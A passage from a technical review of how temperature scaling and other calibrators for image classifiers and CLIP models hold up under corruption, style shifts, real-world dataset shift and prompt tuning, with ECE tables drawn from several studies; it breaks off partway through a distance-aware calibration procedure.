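Temperature scaling still helped on ImageNet in this study, although later papers cite the study as evidence that it fails under shift. It lowered each quartile of ECE by about 0.03. The remaining error grew from 0.031 at the lower quartile to 0.129 at the upper, so the share removed fell from 46% to 21%. The comparison is rough because the quartiles for different methods may come from different corruptions. The falling share is what one would expect if a calibrator removes the overconfidence a model already had on clean images but not the overconfidence that corruption adds. Scaling did do harm on a set of advertising clicks in which the researchers replaced some of the categories at random,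 raising median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that newer classifiers stayed better calibrated under shift. They fitted temperatures on 10,000 ImageNet validation images and tested on the other 40,000, on corrupted copies of those, and on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. As corruption grew, calibration declined more slowly in the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, which don't use convolutions, than in the other families, both before and after temperature scaling. Within a family, larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images but better calibrated on badly corrupted images.

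The EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family was an exception. These models were underconfident on clean images, and their ECE fell as corruption got worse. After Minderer and colleagues scaled them on clean images, their ECE rose with corruption, as it did for the other families. Only this family had been trained with label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class a little below 100% and spreads the remainder over the other classes. The researchers suspected this was the cause, so they trained new networks with different amounts of smoothing. Without scaling, the amount that gave the lowest ECE depended on the severity of the corruption, because the underconfidence caused by smoothing suited only a particular severity. After scaling, the networks trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity.

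### Six classifiers and four calibrators

By 2025, underconfidence was no longer unusual. Hekler and colleagues compared three newer classifiers (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet-50, ViT and Swin Transformer). They used a tenth of the ImageNet validation images to fit four calibrators: temperature scaling, ensemble temperature scaling, a version of isotonic regression that keeps the predicted labels, and splines. They then tested every pairing of classifier and calibrator on the remaining images, on 95 corrupted sets (19 corruptions at five severities), on ImageNet-V2 and on ImageNet-A. They also left the calibration images out of the corrupted sets, so no calibrator was fitted on the clean version of a test image.

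On clean photographs, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt got 86.2% right with an ECE of 0.094, and ViT got 81.8% right with an ECE of 0.038. The newer models' calibration error was mostly underconfidence, which is easy to correct. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and ViT's to 0.021. Isotonic regression and splines did even better on all six models.

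Corruption improved the newer models' raw calibration but made the older models more overconfident. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet-V2, where raw ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

All four calibrators still worked well on the newer models at severities 1 and 2, but the benefit dropped quickly at higher severities. At severities 4 and 5, all four made EVA's calibration worse. EVA's calibration also got worse on ImageNet-V2, a mild shift, after a calibrator was applied. ConvNeXt's calibration improved a lot on ImageNet-V2 but got worse on ImageNet-A. ResNet and ViT improved on both sets, though less on ImageNet-A.

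As the previous section explained, calibration can hurt an underconfident model because it removes the underconfidence that was offsetting the effect of the shift. The ConvNeXt figures for ImageNet-V2 fit this explanation well. If nearly all of the model's clean calibration error of 0.094 was underconfidence, and the shift raised confidence relative to accuracy by 0.02 to 0.04, the raw model would have an error of about 0.06 and the scaled model one of 0.02 to 0.04. Scaling should therefore help, and it did.

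The ImageNet-A result is harder to explain this way, because ConvNeXt's raw ECE there was only slightly lower than on clean photographs. Part of the explanation may be that a single temperature changes moderate scores more than high ones. With two classes and *T* = 0.7, a confidence of 0.95 rises to 0.99, and one of 0.73 rises to 0.81. A model that more often gives moderate scores to difficult photographs would therefore gain more confidence on them from the same temperature, even though less is warranted.

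ResNet's gains on ImageNet-A are weak evidence that its calibrator transferred. The photographs were selected for fooling ResNet-50 models, so almost anything that lowers a ResNet-50's confidence will look like an improvement. After calibration, newer models still had lower ECE than older ones, even under severe shift, so an older model isn't preferable just because calibration appears to help it.

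The more flexible calibrators lost their advantage as the shift grew. On ViT at severity 5, both temperature methods beat isotonic regression and splines. A flexible method can fit the source data's confidence curve in detail, but this helps only if the curve for the shifted data has a similar shape.

Temperature scaling barely changed Swin Transformer's calibration on clean images, and no calibrator changed it much on shifted ones. Hekler and colleagues suspect that something in the model's design is the cause. A simpler possibility is that the model was overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others. The best single temperature would then be close to 1 and would barely change the scores.

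The newer models' behaviour probably doesn't come from their architecture alone. Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned ConvNeXt, BEiT, ViT and ResNet on four sets of medical images, then corrupted the skin-lesion set. This time ECE rose with the error rate for all four models, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The researchers attribute the earlier pattern to training, especially pretraining on huge numbers of similar pictures. However, they tested only one version of each model on ImageNet, and those versions differ in both pretraining and design, so the study cannot separate the two effects. They recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling, which is sensible for mild shifts, but in their ImageNet-A results ConvNeXt was better calibrated without the scaling.

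*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) reports a similar problem with chest X-rays. It fitted a temperature for each disease on one collection, CheXpert, and applied it unchanged to another, MIMIC-CXR. ECE changed little and in no consistent direction, but confidence in wrong answers went up. That increase is expected on any data, because a temperature below 1 raises confidence in every answer, right or wrong. But if a hospital files scans without review when the model's confidence is above a fixed cut-off, more of the model's mistakes will go unreviewed.

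### Real shifts on eight tasks

Corruption is convenient to study because a computer can generate it. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested whether calibrators behave the same way under shifts that occur in practice. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. In one, the models learned to recognise tumour tissue in slides from three hospitals and were tested on slides from two others, which used different stains. Other tasks changed the mammography scanner, the location of wildlife photographs, or the mix of subtypes within each class. The DomainNet task changed the style of images across 345 classes. Its models trained on photographs and were tested on clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches.

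The researchers combined five training losses with ten calibration options. The choice of calibrator mattered much less than the contents of the calibration set. Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and a newer method that sets a separate temperature for each image all did better under shift when the calibration set included some unrelated photographs of textures, such as fabric or bark. With the textures included, the differences between calibrators were not statistically significant. Plain temperature scaling was the most consistent and at least as good as the newer method, which was designed for shifted data.

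To apply this trick, an engineer adds textures equal to about 10% of the calibration set, gives each one a target of equal probability for every class, and fits the temperature as usual. The loss on a texture is lowest when the model's probabilities are equal, which they approach only as the temperature grows without limit, so the textures always pull the fitted temperature upwards. This lowers the model's confidence further than the source data justify, though the textures provide no information about tumours or sketches.

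This explains why the textures improve calibration on shifted data but worsen it on the source data. Suppose they leave a model underconfident by 0.06 on the source data. If a shift adds 0.12 of overconfidence, the model ends up overconfident by 0.06 instead of 0.12, but without a shift it stays underconfident by 0.06. Roschewitz and colleagues found this kind of trade-off on several tasks. They chose 10% after comparing different amounts on both kinds of data, so their results may slightly overstate how well the method works.

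The advice changes for ensembles. When the researchers averaged three models, adding textures often made calibration under shift worse. Averaging already lowers confidence, since an ensemble's confidence is never higher than its members' average and is lower whenever they disagree about the top class. If members disagree more on unfamiliar images, confidence falls most on those images, as it should. Adding textures as well probably lowers confidence too far.

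Fitting a temperature to each ensemble member before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data, while fitting one to the averaged ensemble gave better calibration on source data. A temperature fitted after averaging can undo the reduction in confidence that averaging produced.

Their practical recommendations are:

- Start from a foundation model (a large model pretrained on broad data, such as CLIP's image encoder) instead of training from scratch. This improved calibration under shift whichever calibrator they used.
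- For a single model, use temperature scaling with a few unrelated images in the calibration set.
- For an ensemble, apply ordinary temperature scaling to each member and then average.
- Don't bother with a special training loss if a calibrator will follow. If none will, combine label smoothing with a penalty on overly certain predictions. For models trained from scratch, this gave the lowest raw ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks.

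### When the average hides the effect

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues tested temperature scaling on satellite and aerial images in *Beyond Accuracy* (August 2026). They froze 16 image encoders and trained a linear classifier on top of each for four tasks. For each encoder and task, they fitted a temperature on 400 clean images, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur. At the third of five levels of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%.

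Under this level of cloud, scaling barely changed average ECE, but it raised ECE a lot for some encoders and lowered it a lot for others. The average went from 0.400 to 0.403 for the eight encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the seven pretrained on ordinary photographs. The sixteenth encoder was an untrained baseline. The table shows the three encoders with the largest increases in ECE and the three with the largest decreases.

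| Encoder | ECE, clean | ECE, cloud | Change in ECE after scaling | Change in NLL after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Tiny | 0.064 | 0.09 | +0.069 | +0.11 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.039 | 0.30 | +0.044 | +0.20 |
| DOFA-Base | 0.039 | 0.26 | +0.043 | +0.19 |
| OLMo-Base | 0.044 | 0.44 | −0.022 | −0.48 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.030 | 0.27 | −0.025 | −0.17 |
| Prithvi | 0.062 | 0.59 | −0.066 | −3.28 |

For Swin-Tiny, ResNet-18, DOFA-Base and Prithvi, scaling changed the calibration error under cloud by about as much as the original error on clean images, as expected if scaling removes only the clean-image error. Prithvi was probably overconfident on clean images, so scaling slightly reduced its much larger overconfidence under cloud. The other three were probably underconfident on clean images, which had partly offset their overconfidence under cloud until scaling removed it. Swin-Tiny was the best-calibrated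 encoder under cloud before scaling, and its ECE there rose from about 0.09 to 0.16.

On average across all 16 encoders, scaling looks slightly harmful by ECE, which rose by 0.006, and clearly helpful by NLL, which fell by 0.20. But nearly all of the NLL improvement comes from Prithvi. Without it, the average change in NLL is +0.004, which is practically zero. ECE and NLL changed in the same direction for 14 of the 16 encoders.

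NLL can improve this much with little change in ECE because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With two classes, lowering a wrong answer's confidence from 0.999 to 0.99 cuts its NLL by 2.3 but shrinks the gap between confidence and accuracy that ECE measures by only 0.009. After scaling, Prithvi's confidence was less extreme but still far too high.

Discrimination got worse under cloud too. On clean images, discarding the least confident 10% of answers made the rest more accurate. This gain shrank towards zero as the cloud thickened, because many errors had high confidence. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian-process probe, which is designed to express uncertainty, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled ECE on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Roschewitz and colleagues found a smaller version of this trade-off with textures.

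### From corruption to style

Corruption experiments use damaged copies of the clean test photographs, with the same classes in the same proportions, so any rise in calibration error must come from the damage. A collection of sketches can't isolate the cause this way. The most dependable result is that confidence usually falls less than accuracy, so a calibrator fitted on clean data tends to leave a model overconfident. ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, which contain real photographs, fit this pattern, and sketches probably do too.

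A sketch has no severity level, so we can't use that scale to estimate the size of the effect. Heavy cloud or noise destroys information until nobody could identify the picture. A clear drawing of a dog is still easy to recognise, but it lacks the fur, colour and background that a classifier may rely on. There is therefore no reason to expect a calibrator that works up to severity 3 to work on drawings.

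Good calibration under one corruption doesn't reliably carry over to another. Swin-Tiny had the lowest ECE of the 16 satellite encoders under moderate cloud but was only average under motion blur. The encoders' ECE ranking on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud (rank correlation 0.07). By contrast, Minderer and colleagues found that the model families with the best combinations of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet stayed ahead on ImageNet-R's artistic renditions. The two findings are compatible because Minderer and colleagues compared families that differed widely in accuracy and calibration, while the satellite encoders were nearly all well calibrated on clean images.

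For ImageNet-R, Minderer and colleagues fitted temperatures with all 1,000 classes but kept only the 200 relevant ones when they tested on renditions. Removing classes raises confidence in those that remain, whatever the picture looks like. In the earlier example of a top class that leads 999 rivals by 9 logits each, cutting the rivals to 199 raises its confidence from 0.89 to 0.98. Accuracy also rises, but not necessarily by the same amount, so some of the measured error may come from the shorter class list rather than the change in style.

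Rankings of calibrators on one benchmark may not hold on another either. The method that sets a separate temperature for each image had the best published results on corrupted ImageNet and CIFAR-10 but no clear advantage on the eight tasks of Roschewitz and colleagues. Their DomainNet results are more relevant to style, and calibration with textures came out ahead there too. However, they averaged over five styles, so their results wouldn't show whether a calibrator did well on paintings but badly on quick drawings.

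Dong and colleagues calibrated a large vision transformer on ImageNet photographs and tested it on ImageNet-Sketch. Calibration error was 14 to 38 times as high on the sketches as on the photographs, depending on which of three metrics they used. Error also rose in the other direction. When they calibrated a ResNet-50 on art, cartoons and sketches and tested it on photographs, the error was 6 to 18 times as high as on the source images, even though the source images covered three styles. These figures measure how much calibration the models lost on new images, but not whether they would have done better on those images without a calibrator.

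## CLIP without further training: sketches, renditions and hard photographs

The studies in this section test *zero-shot* CLIP, which means CLIP with no further training. An ImageNet classifier and its calibrator are both fitted on similar photographs, not on sketches. CLIP's training pictures came from across the web and probably included many drawings and paintings, and CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's list of classes. A temperature fitted on ImageNet photographs might therefore carry over to sketches better for CLIP than for an ImageNet classifier.

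In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ordinary ImageNet classifiers. They fitted each model's temperature on half of the ImageNet validation set, then measured calibration on the other half and on shifted sets, including ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A.

Before scaling, CLIP was not consistently better calibrated than other models. CLIP models trained on an 80-million-picture subset of LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, were much worse calibrated than standard classifiers. After scaling, zero-shot CLIP models had lower calibration error than other models of similar accuracy, both on ImageNet and on shifted sets. On ImageNet-A, scaling lowered CLIP's calibration error but did not clearly help the other models. That fits the mixed results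 of Hekler and colleagues, who found that scaling helped ResNet but hurt ConvNeXt on ImageNet-A.

These results appear in scatter plots, which show the direction of the change more clearly than its size. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) extends the study to 84 zero-shot models and reports numerical results for some of them. The table shows ECE on the shifted sets before and after scaling, for two sizes of image encoder. WIT is OpenAI's own training dataset, and the other names are datasets that other groups assembled from the web.

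| Training data | ViT-B/16 (smaller) | ViT-L/14 (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| WIT | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.06 → 0.05 |
| LAION-400M | 0.13 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.06 |
| LAION-2B | 0.13 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.04 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.09 → 0.06 |
| DFN-2B | 0.12 → 0.07 | 0.07 → 0.04 |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 0.06 → 0.07 | 0.03 → 0.04 |
| CommonPool, filtered | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.08 → 0.03 |

Scaling lowered the error of 11 of these 14 models and raised it by 0.01 for the other three. Errors ranged from 0.03 to 0.17 before scaling and from 0.03 to 0.08 after. The LAION models improved most because they started with the largest errors, while OpenAI's original CLIP hardly improved. These figures are averages over several test sets, so we can't tell from them whether scaling helped on hard photographs but hurt on renditions.

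### How much the calibration set matters

A calibrator for CLIP is of little use if it must be refitted for every new list of classes. In *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) fitted one temperature per model on ImageNet, using the description "a photo of" followed by the class name. They then reused each temperature with other descriptions on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SUN397, a collection of scenes.

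The borrowed temperature lowered average ECE for all nine models tested. For the seven with vision transformers, the mean fell from 0.047 to 0.024. A temperature fitted on labelled examples from the target set lowered it to 0.010. Across the nine models, ECE was 1.8 to 3.4 times as high with the borrowed temperature as with the target-fitted one.

The best temperature was nearly the same for every dataset and wording, about 1.55 for one model and 1.35 for another, although the number of classes ranged from 10 to 1,000. Dividing by 1.55 means multiplying CLIP's similarities by about 65 instead of 100. In the earlier example with similarities of 0.30 and 0.27, this lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.87. The three test sets contain ordinary photographs, so the experiment tests new classes and wording but gives little evidence about style.

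Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) also examined style in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*. They tested 35 models, including CLIP variants, BLIP and SigLIP, and changed one property of the calibration set at a time.

- **Distribution.** With temperatures fitted on ImageNet photographs, the average ECE of the vision-language models fell to about 0.05, against 0.15 for classifiers trained on ImageNet. The comparison covered ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch as well as ordinary photographs.
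- **Classes.** Temperatures fitted on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, or on the photographs in DomainNet, which has 345, still lowered ECE considerably on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The same held for ImageNet-A.
- **Granularity.** The researchers fitted temperatures with broad classes such as "bag" and tested on narrow ones such as "backpack", then did the reverse. The mismatch cost a little accuracy in the calibration, but the result was still much better than no scaling.
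- **Size.** ECE stopped improving after 40 to 50 calibration images, far fewer than one per class for ImageNet. Vector scaling, with its many more parameters, needed about 5,000.
- **Wording.** A temperature fitted with a single description worked with other hand-written descriptions and with ones that a language model wrote.

They also tried to predict the error from the distance between the calibration images and the target images, measured on a neural network's features. The correlation was weak, and the error also depended heavily on how well the two lists of classes matched. An engineer therefore can't rank candidate calibration sets by image similarity alone.

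In their most practical experiment, the researchers used no real photographs for calibration. GPT-3 wrote descriptions of each class, the image generator Stable Diffusion turned them into pictures, and the researchers fitted a temperature on one picture per class. On sketches from four groups of ImageNet classes, average ECE fell from 0.17 to 0.07. In the group that did worst, a set of animal classes, it fell from 0.22 to 0.12 with 68 generated pictures.

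Most of the study's results are averages or box plots over many models, and an average can hide large changes in opposite directions, as the satellite experiments in the previous section showed. The models date from 2023 or earlier. Tu and colleagues left out models that generate answers, such as LLaVA, and warned that their findings might not extend to tasks such as object detection.

They also report a correlation above 0.90 between average calibrated confidence and accuracy on shifted data. Each point in that correlation is a whole model, so the result could help someone pick the more accurate of two models, but it doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence ranks its own answers.

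### Results that point the other way

In *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models*, Baumann, Li and colleagues (2024) compared their own method with temperature scaling and got much less favourable results from temperature scaling. They chose the temperature with the lowest NLL on the ImageNet validation set and used it for every test set. Two of their models, ViT-B-32 and the larger ViT-L-14, come from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. The third, SigLIP-Base, is a Google model that also has an image encoder and a text encoder. SigLIP is trained to judge separately whether each picture and caption match, whereas CLIP is trained to pick the matching caption for each picture from several candidates.

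The table gives ECE before and after scaling, with accuracy in brackets.

| Test set | CLIP ViT-B-32 | CLIP ViT-L-14 | SigLIP-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 0.066 → 0.055 (69%) | 0.095 → 0.049 (72%) | 0.043 → 0.063 (82%) |
| Food-101 | 0.039 → 0.047 (80%) | 0.031 → 0.030 (87%) | 0.017 → 0.055 (89%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 → 0.019 (94%) | 0.010 → 0.014 (96%) | 0.009 → 0.029 (93%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.063 → 0.031 (74%) | 0.057 → 0.026 (77%) | 0.020 → 0.045 (71%) |
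| UCF101 (human actions) | 0.115 → 0.036 (60%) | 0.107 → 0.034 (70%) | 0.127 → 0.067 (60%) |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.087 → 0.027 (67%) | 0.086 → 0.015 (71%) | 0.038 → 0.028 (68%) |
| ImageNet-R | 0.052 → 0.048 (75%) | 0.021 → 0.052 (86%) | 0.014 → 0.049 (90%) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.16 → 0.13 (51%) | – | – |
| ImageNet-A | 0.33 → 0.18 (26%) | – | – |

Scaling raised SigLIP's ECE on five of seven sets and more than tripled it on artistic renditions. It also more than doubled the larger CLIP's ECE on renditions. But on ImageNet-A it cut the smaller CLIP's ECE by nearly half, in line with what Tu and colleagues found.

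The error of 0.18 is still large, and exceeds the unscaled error of any of the three models on any of the ordinary photograph sets. The model gets only 26% of these photographs right, so underconfidence can account for at most 0.26 of the original error of 0.33, and in practice nearly all of it must be overconfidence. In that case, average confidence was about 0.59 before scaling and 0.44 after, so someone who trusted the scaled scores would expect 44 right answers in every 100 and get 26. A higher temperature would reduce the error further but make the model underconfident on ordinary photographs.

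Temperature scaling lowered ECE on sketches by only 0.03, to 0.13, which is puzzling because the same temperature should lower confidence on sketches about as much as on ImageNet-A. The spread of the losses on individual pictures shrank by 28% on ImageNet-A but by only 6% on sketches, as if a milder temperature had been used for the sketches. In the experiment with generated pictures, Tu and colleagues started from almost the same error on sketches, 0.17, and reached 0.07. Temperature scaling may therefore be able to bring CLIP's error on sketches below 0.13, although one result from one model isn't enough to confirm this.

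### Does the direction of the error explain the difference?

The effect of scaling on shifted data depends on whether the model was overconfident or underconfident on the source data. ECE doesn't distinguish between the two, but the fitted temperature does. Both temperatures that Levine and colleagues report are above 1, so their models were overconfident on ImageNet and scaling lowered their confidence. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* that a higher temperature lowers the top confidence for every picture whose class scores are not all equal. Scaling with these temperatures therefore lowers confidence on every test set, whether or not the model is overconfident there.

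The temperatures for the three models in the table above were almost certainly all above 1, with SigLIP's the closest to 1. A temperature above 1 shrinks the large losses from confident mistakes and increases the tiny losses from confident right answers, so the losses on individual pictures become less spread out. This spread fell for all three models on all seven shared test sets, by roughly a fifth for the two CLIP models and a tenth for SigLIP.

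In the sketch experiment with generated pictures, the models' average ECE before scaling was 0.17, and their average confidence differed from their accuracy by 16.5 points. These two numbers can be so close only if each model's calibration errors nearly all go in the same direction. The models were probably overconfident, since scaling usually made CLIP models less confident and reduced this error.

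The two groups of researchers largely agree on the calibration error that remains after scaling, and differ mainly in how large it was before. On ImageNet-A, and probably on sketches, CLIP was still clearly overconfident, so lowering its confidence helped. On renditions, the larger CLIP and SigLIP were already close to calibrated, and the same correction left them underconfident. After scaling, all three models had an ECE of about 0.05 on ImageNet-R, the same as the average Tu and colleagues report across their 35 models.

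The table follows this pattern closely. Scaling lowered ECE in all 12 cases where it started above 0.05 and raised it in nine of the 11 where it started below. Some of this is inevitable, since a small error has little room to fall. Accuracy predicts whether scaling will raise or lower ECE almost as well. When accuracy was above 80%, scaling raised ECE in eight of nine cases and left it practically unchanged in the ninth. When accuracy was below 80%, scaling lowered ECE in 13 of 14 cases.

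For these models, the ImageNet temperature harmed calibration on *easy* target sets, whereas the usual worry about shift concerns hard ones. Renditions are easy for CLIP partly because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes. The temperature was fitted on a task with 1,000 classes, where the models made more confident mistakes. The 80% threshold is drawn from these same 23 cases, so it needs testing on other models. But estimating accuracy takes little work, and an engineer who finds that CLIP does much better on the target than on ImageNet has good reason to compare scaled and unscaled confidence before choosing.

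*Language as a Label*, a small 2025 study of how well models recognise everyday postures, found that a single temperature helped CLIP-type models more than SigLIP. The paper attributes this to training: SigLIP isn't trained to make classes compete, so applying softmax to its scores doesn't produce probabilities. This is plausible, but hard to reconcile with unscaled SigLIP-Base's ECE of 0.02 or less on four of the seven sets above. Tu and colleagues also found that scaling lowered the average ECE of a larger SigLIP model from 0.07 to 0.04. Their average included harder sets such as ImageNet-A, where lower confidence is likely to improve calibration, so their result is compatible with scaling doing harm on renditions.

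These findings are for CLIP as its developers released it. Jiang and colleagues show that methods that adapt the model to unlabelled test images often make it overconfident again.

### A different amount of caution for each picture

Using a single temperature lowers CLIP's confidence on both easy renditions and hard photographs. Baumann and colleagues designed BayesVLM to lower confidence by an amount that depends on the image.

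1. Keep both encoders fixed, and treat only the last layer of each as uncertain. These layers are *projections*, matrices that map the encoders' outputs into the space where CLIP compares images with text.
2. Estimate how precisely the training data determine each projection. If a small change to the weights would make the training loss much worse, the data pin those weights down, and if the loss hardly changes, many other values would have done equally well. The *Laplace approximation* turns this into a bell-shaped distribution centred on the trained weights, narrow where the loss curves steeply and wide where it is flat. The researchers measured the curvature on 327,680 captioned pictures from LAION-400M, treating the image side and the text side as independent to keep the calculation manageable.
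3. Set how many examples this sample should stand for. The more it stands for, the narrower the distribution. They picked the number that gave the lowest NLL on 1,097 ImageNet pictures from 100 classes.
4. For a new picture, pass the uncertainty on to the embedding. Each coordinate now has a mean μ and a variance σ². The variance is larger when the encoder's output is unlike its outputs on the LAION sample.
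5. Compute the expected cosine similarity between the image embedding *g* and the text embedding *h*, along with its variance, and convert both into class probabilities.

The expected similarity in the last step is approximately

E[cos(g, h)] ≈ Σ μ_g μ_h / (√Σ(μ_g² + σ_g²) × √Σ(μ_h² + σ_h²))

where each sum runs over the coordinates. Without the variances, this is the ordinary cosine similarity. The variances appear only in the denominator, so uncertainty pulls every similarity towards zero and brings the classes closer together. Suppose the image's variances add 21% to the sum in the first square root. Its similarities all shrink by a factor of 1.1, just as if that picture had its own temperature of 1.1. The variance of the similarity lowers the confidence further.

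Because the class descriptions have their own variances, BayesVLM can also change the predicted class, so it isn't a post-hoc calibrator in the strict sense. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 26.7% on ImageNet-A and fell from 51.0% to 50.6% on sketches.

The table compares it with temperature scaling on the shifted sets.

| Model and test set | Unscaled ECE | Temperature scaling | BayesVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
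| CLIP ViT-B-32, ImageNet-Sketch | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| CLIP ViT-B-32, ImageNet-A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| CLIP ViT-B-32, ImageNet-R | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.018 |
| CLIP ViT-L-14, ImageNet-R | 0.021 | 0.052 | 0.022 |
| SigLIP-Base, ImageNet-R | 0.014 | 0.049 | 0.028 |

BayesVLM did better than temperature scaling on sketches and renditions, and avoided most of the harm that scaling did to the two more accurate models. But it still doubled SigLIP's error on renditions. Part of the reason may be that the researchers had to measure the curvature on LAION pictures, because Google has not released SigLIP's training data.

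On ImageNet-A, plain temperature scaling did better than BayesVLM, probably because the images are ordinary photographs of hard subjects. The encoder's output for them may resemble its output for familiar pictures, in which case BayesVLM would add little uncertainty. It can detect sketches more easily because they look different from most training pictures. Averaging CLIP's predictions over many crops of each photograph, which changes its answers, helped more than either calibrator. It raised accuracy from 26% to 39% and lowered ECE to 0.23, but took about 80 times as much computation.

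Baumann and colleagues also tested how much BayesVLM depends on the images used to measure the curvature. They distorted these LAION images and left the test images unchanged. With undistorted LAION images, the smaller CLIP's ECE on ImageNet-R was 0.017. Full grayscale conversion raised it only to 0.020, and the most severe JPEG compression raised it to 0.032. Blurring raised it the most, to 0.030 at a blur radius of 20, 0.057 at 30 and 0.122 at 50. At a radius of 30 or more, the method was worse than leaving CLIP uncalibrated.

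Accuracy on ImageNet-R hardly changed in any of these tests, so almost all the harm was to the confidence estimates. The loss also varied less from picture to picture as the blur increased, which suggests that CLIP had become underconfident. If every picture in the fitting sample is blurred, a sharp picture differs from all of them, and the method lowers the confidence even when the answer is right. Baumann and colleagues conclude that BayesVLM tolerates mild changes of style in the fitting data as long as the objects remain recognisable. Grayscale is a mild test of this, because it keeps the shading and texture that a line drawing leaves out.

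## CLIP after tuning: new classes and changing models

Developers often adapt CLIP to their own task. *Prompt tuning* replaces hand-written words such as "a photo of a" with vectors learned from a few labelled pictures. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights of the encoders. *Test-time adaptation* adjusts the model during use, without labels.

All three change the scores that a calibrator receives, so a calibrator can fail even if the pictures stay the same. Suppose CLIP chooses between two classes, has a confidence of 0.80 on a group of pictures, and is right on 80% of them. If adaptation multiplies every logit by 1.5, the gap between the two logits grows from 1.39 to 2.08 and confidence rises to 0.89, but the answers don't change, so 80% of them are still right. A temperature fitted before the change would not correct this overconfidence.

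Refitting the calibrator after adaptation solves this problem, but the refitted calibrator can still fail on classes not used in tuning, on new kinds of pictures, or when the model changes again.

### New class names

The best-known prompt-tuning method, CoOp, puts a short row of adjustable vectors in front of every class name. It keeps both encoders frozen and tunes only these vectors to minimise cross-entropy on the labelled pictures. Because all classes share the vectors, the tuned model can be applied to a class that was not in the tuning data by putting the learned vectors in front of its name.

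Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, tested whether a calibrator works for these new names. They split the classes in each of 11 datasets in half and tuned CLIP on 16 pictures per class from the first half. They fitted a temperature on that half and tested it on both. The table gives average ECE before and after scaling for CoOp, six related methods and untuned CLIP.

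| Tuning method | Tuned classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 → 0.038 | 0.044 → 0.052 |
| CoOp | 0.030 → 0.026 | 0.138 → 0.130 |
| MaPLe | 0.028 → 0.026 | 0.058 → 0.067 |
| CoCoOp | 0.037 → 0.033 | 0.063 → 0.092 |
| PromptSRC | 0.038 → 0.025 | 0.038 → 0.068 |
| ProDA | 0.051 → 0.030 | 0.043 → 0.077 |
| KgCoOp | 0.058 → 0.028 | 0.044 → 0.085 |
| ProGrad | 0.058 → 0.025 | 0.042 → 0.103 |

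Scaling lowered ECE on the tuned classes for all seven tuning methods, but raised it on new classes for six of them. The exception, CoOp, improved only slightly and still had by far the largest ECE.

Tuned models tend to be underconfident on the classes they were tuned on and overconfident on new ones. A temperature fitted on the tuned classes is then below 1, so it also raises confidence on the new classes, where it is already too high. Consistent with this explanation, the four methods that gained most from temperature scaling on the tuned classes (ProGrad, KgCoOp, ProDA and PromptSRC) were also the four it harmed most on new classes, in the same order.

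No single temperature can calibrate both the tuned classes and the new ones. When Wang and colleagues fitted CoOp's temperature on labelled pictures of the new classes instead, ECE on those classes fell from 0.138 to 0.076, but ECE on the tuned classes rose from 0.030 to 0.131. They also tried a more complex calibrator, which also used the distance between a picture's embedding and those of the calibration pictures. Fitted on the tuned classes, it raised average ECE on new classes for all seven methods.

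*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) found the same directions of change for the three methods it tested. On new classes, ECE was higher with temperature scaling than without it for MaPLe (0.073 against 0.058) and KgCoOp (0.052 against 0.037), but lower for CoOp (0.095 against 0.125). Accuracy also differs between the scaled and unscaled results. Temperature scaling can't change accuracy, so the paper probably compared separately tuned models, which may explain some of the difference in ECE.

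### A correction that depends on the class name

Wang and colleagues found that a tuned model tends to be more confident, and more overconfident, when it predicts a new class whose text embedding is far from those of the tuned classes. On a dataset of car models, a temperature fitted on the tuned classes made this pattern worse. The pattern probably arises because tuning aligns pictures with text only for class names similar to the ones it used.

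Their *distance-aware calibration* therefore gives each new class its own temperature:

1. Compute the text embedding of the new class with the original CLIP, and take its average distance *d* to the five nearest tuned classes.
2. Do the same with the tuned model to get a distance *d′*.
3. Compute the factor γ = exp(−d′) / exp(−d) = exp(d − d′).
4. Whenever the tuned model predicts this class, multiply all the logits for that picture by γ.

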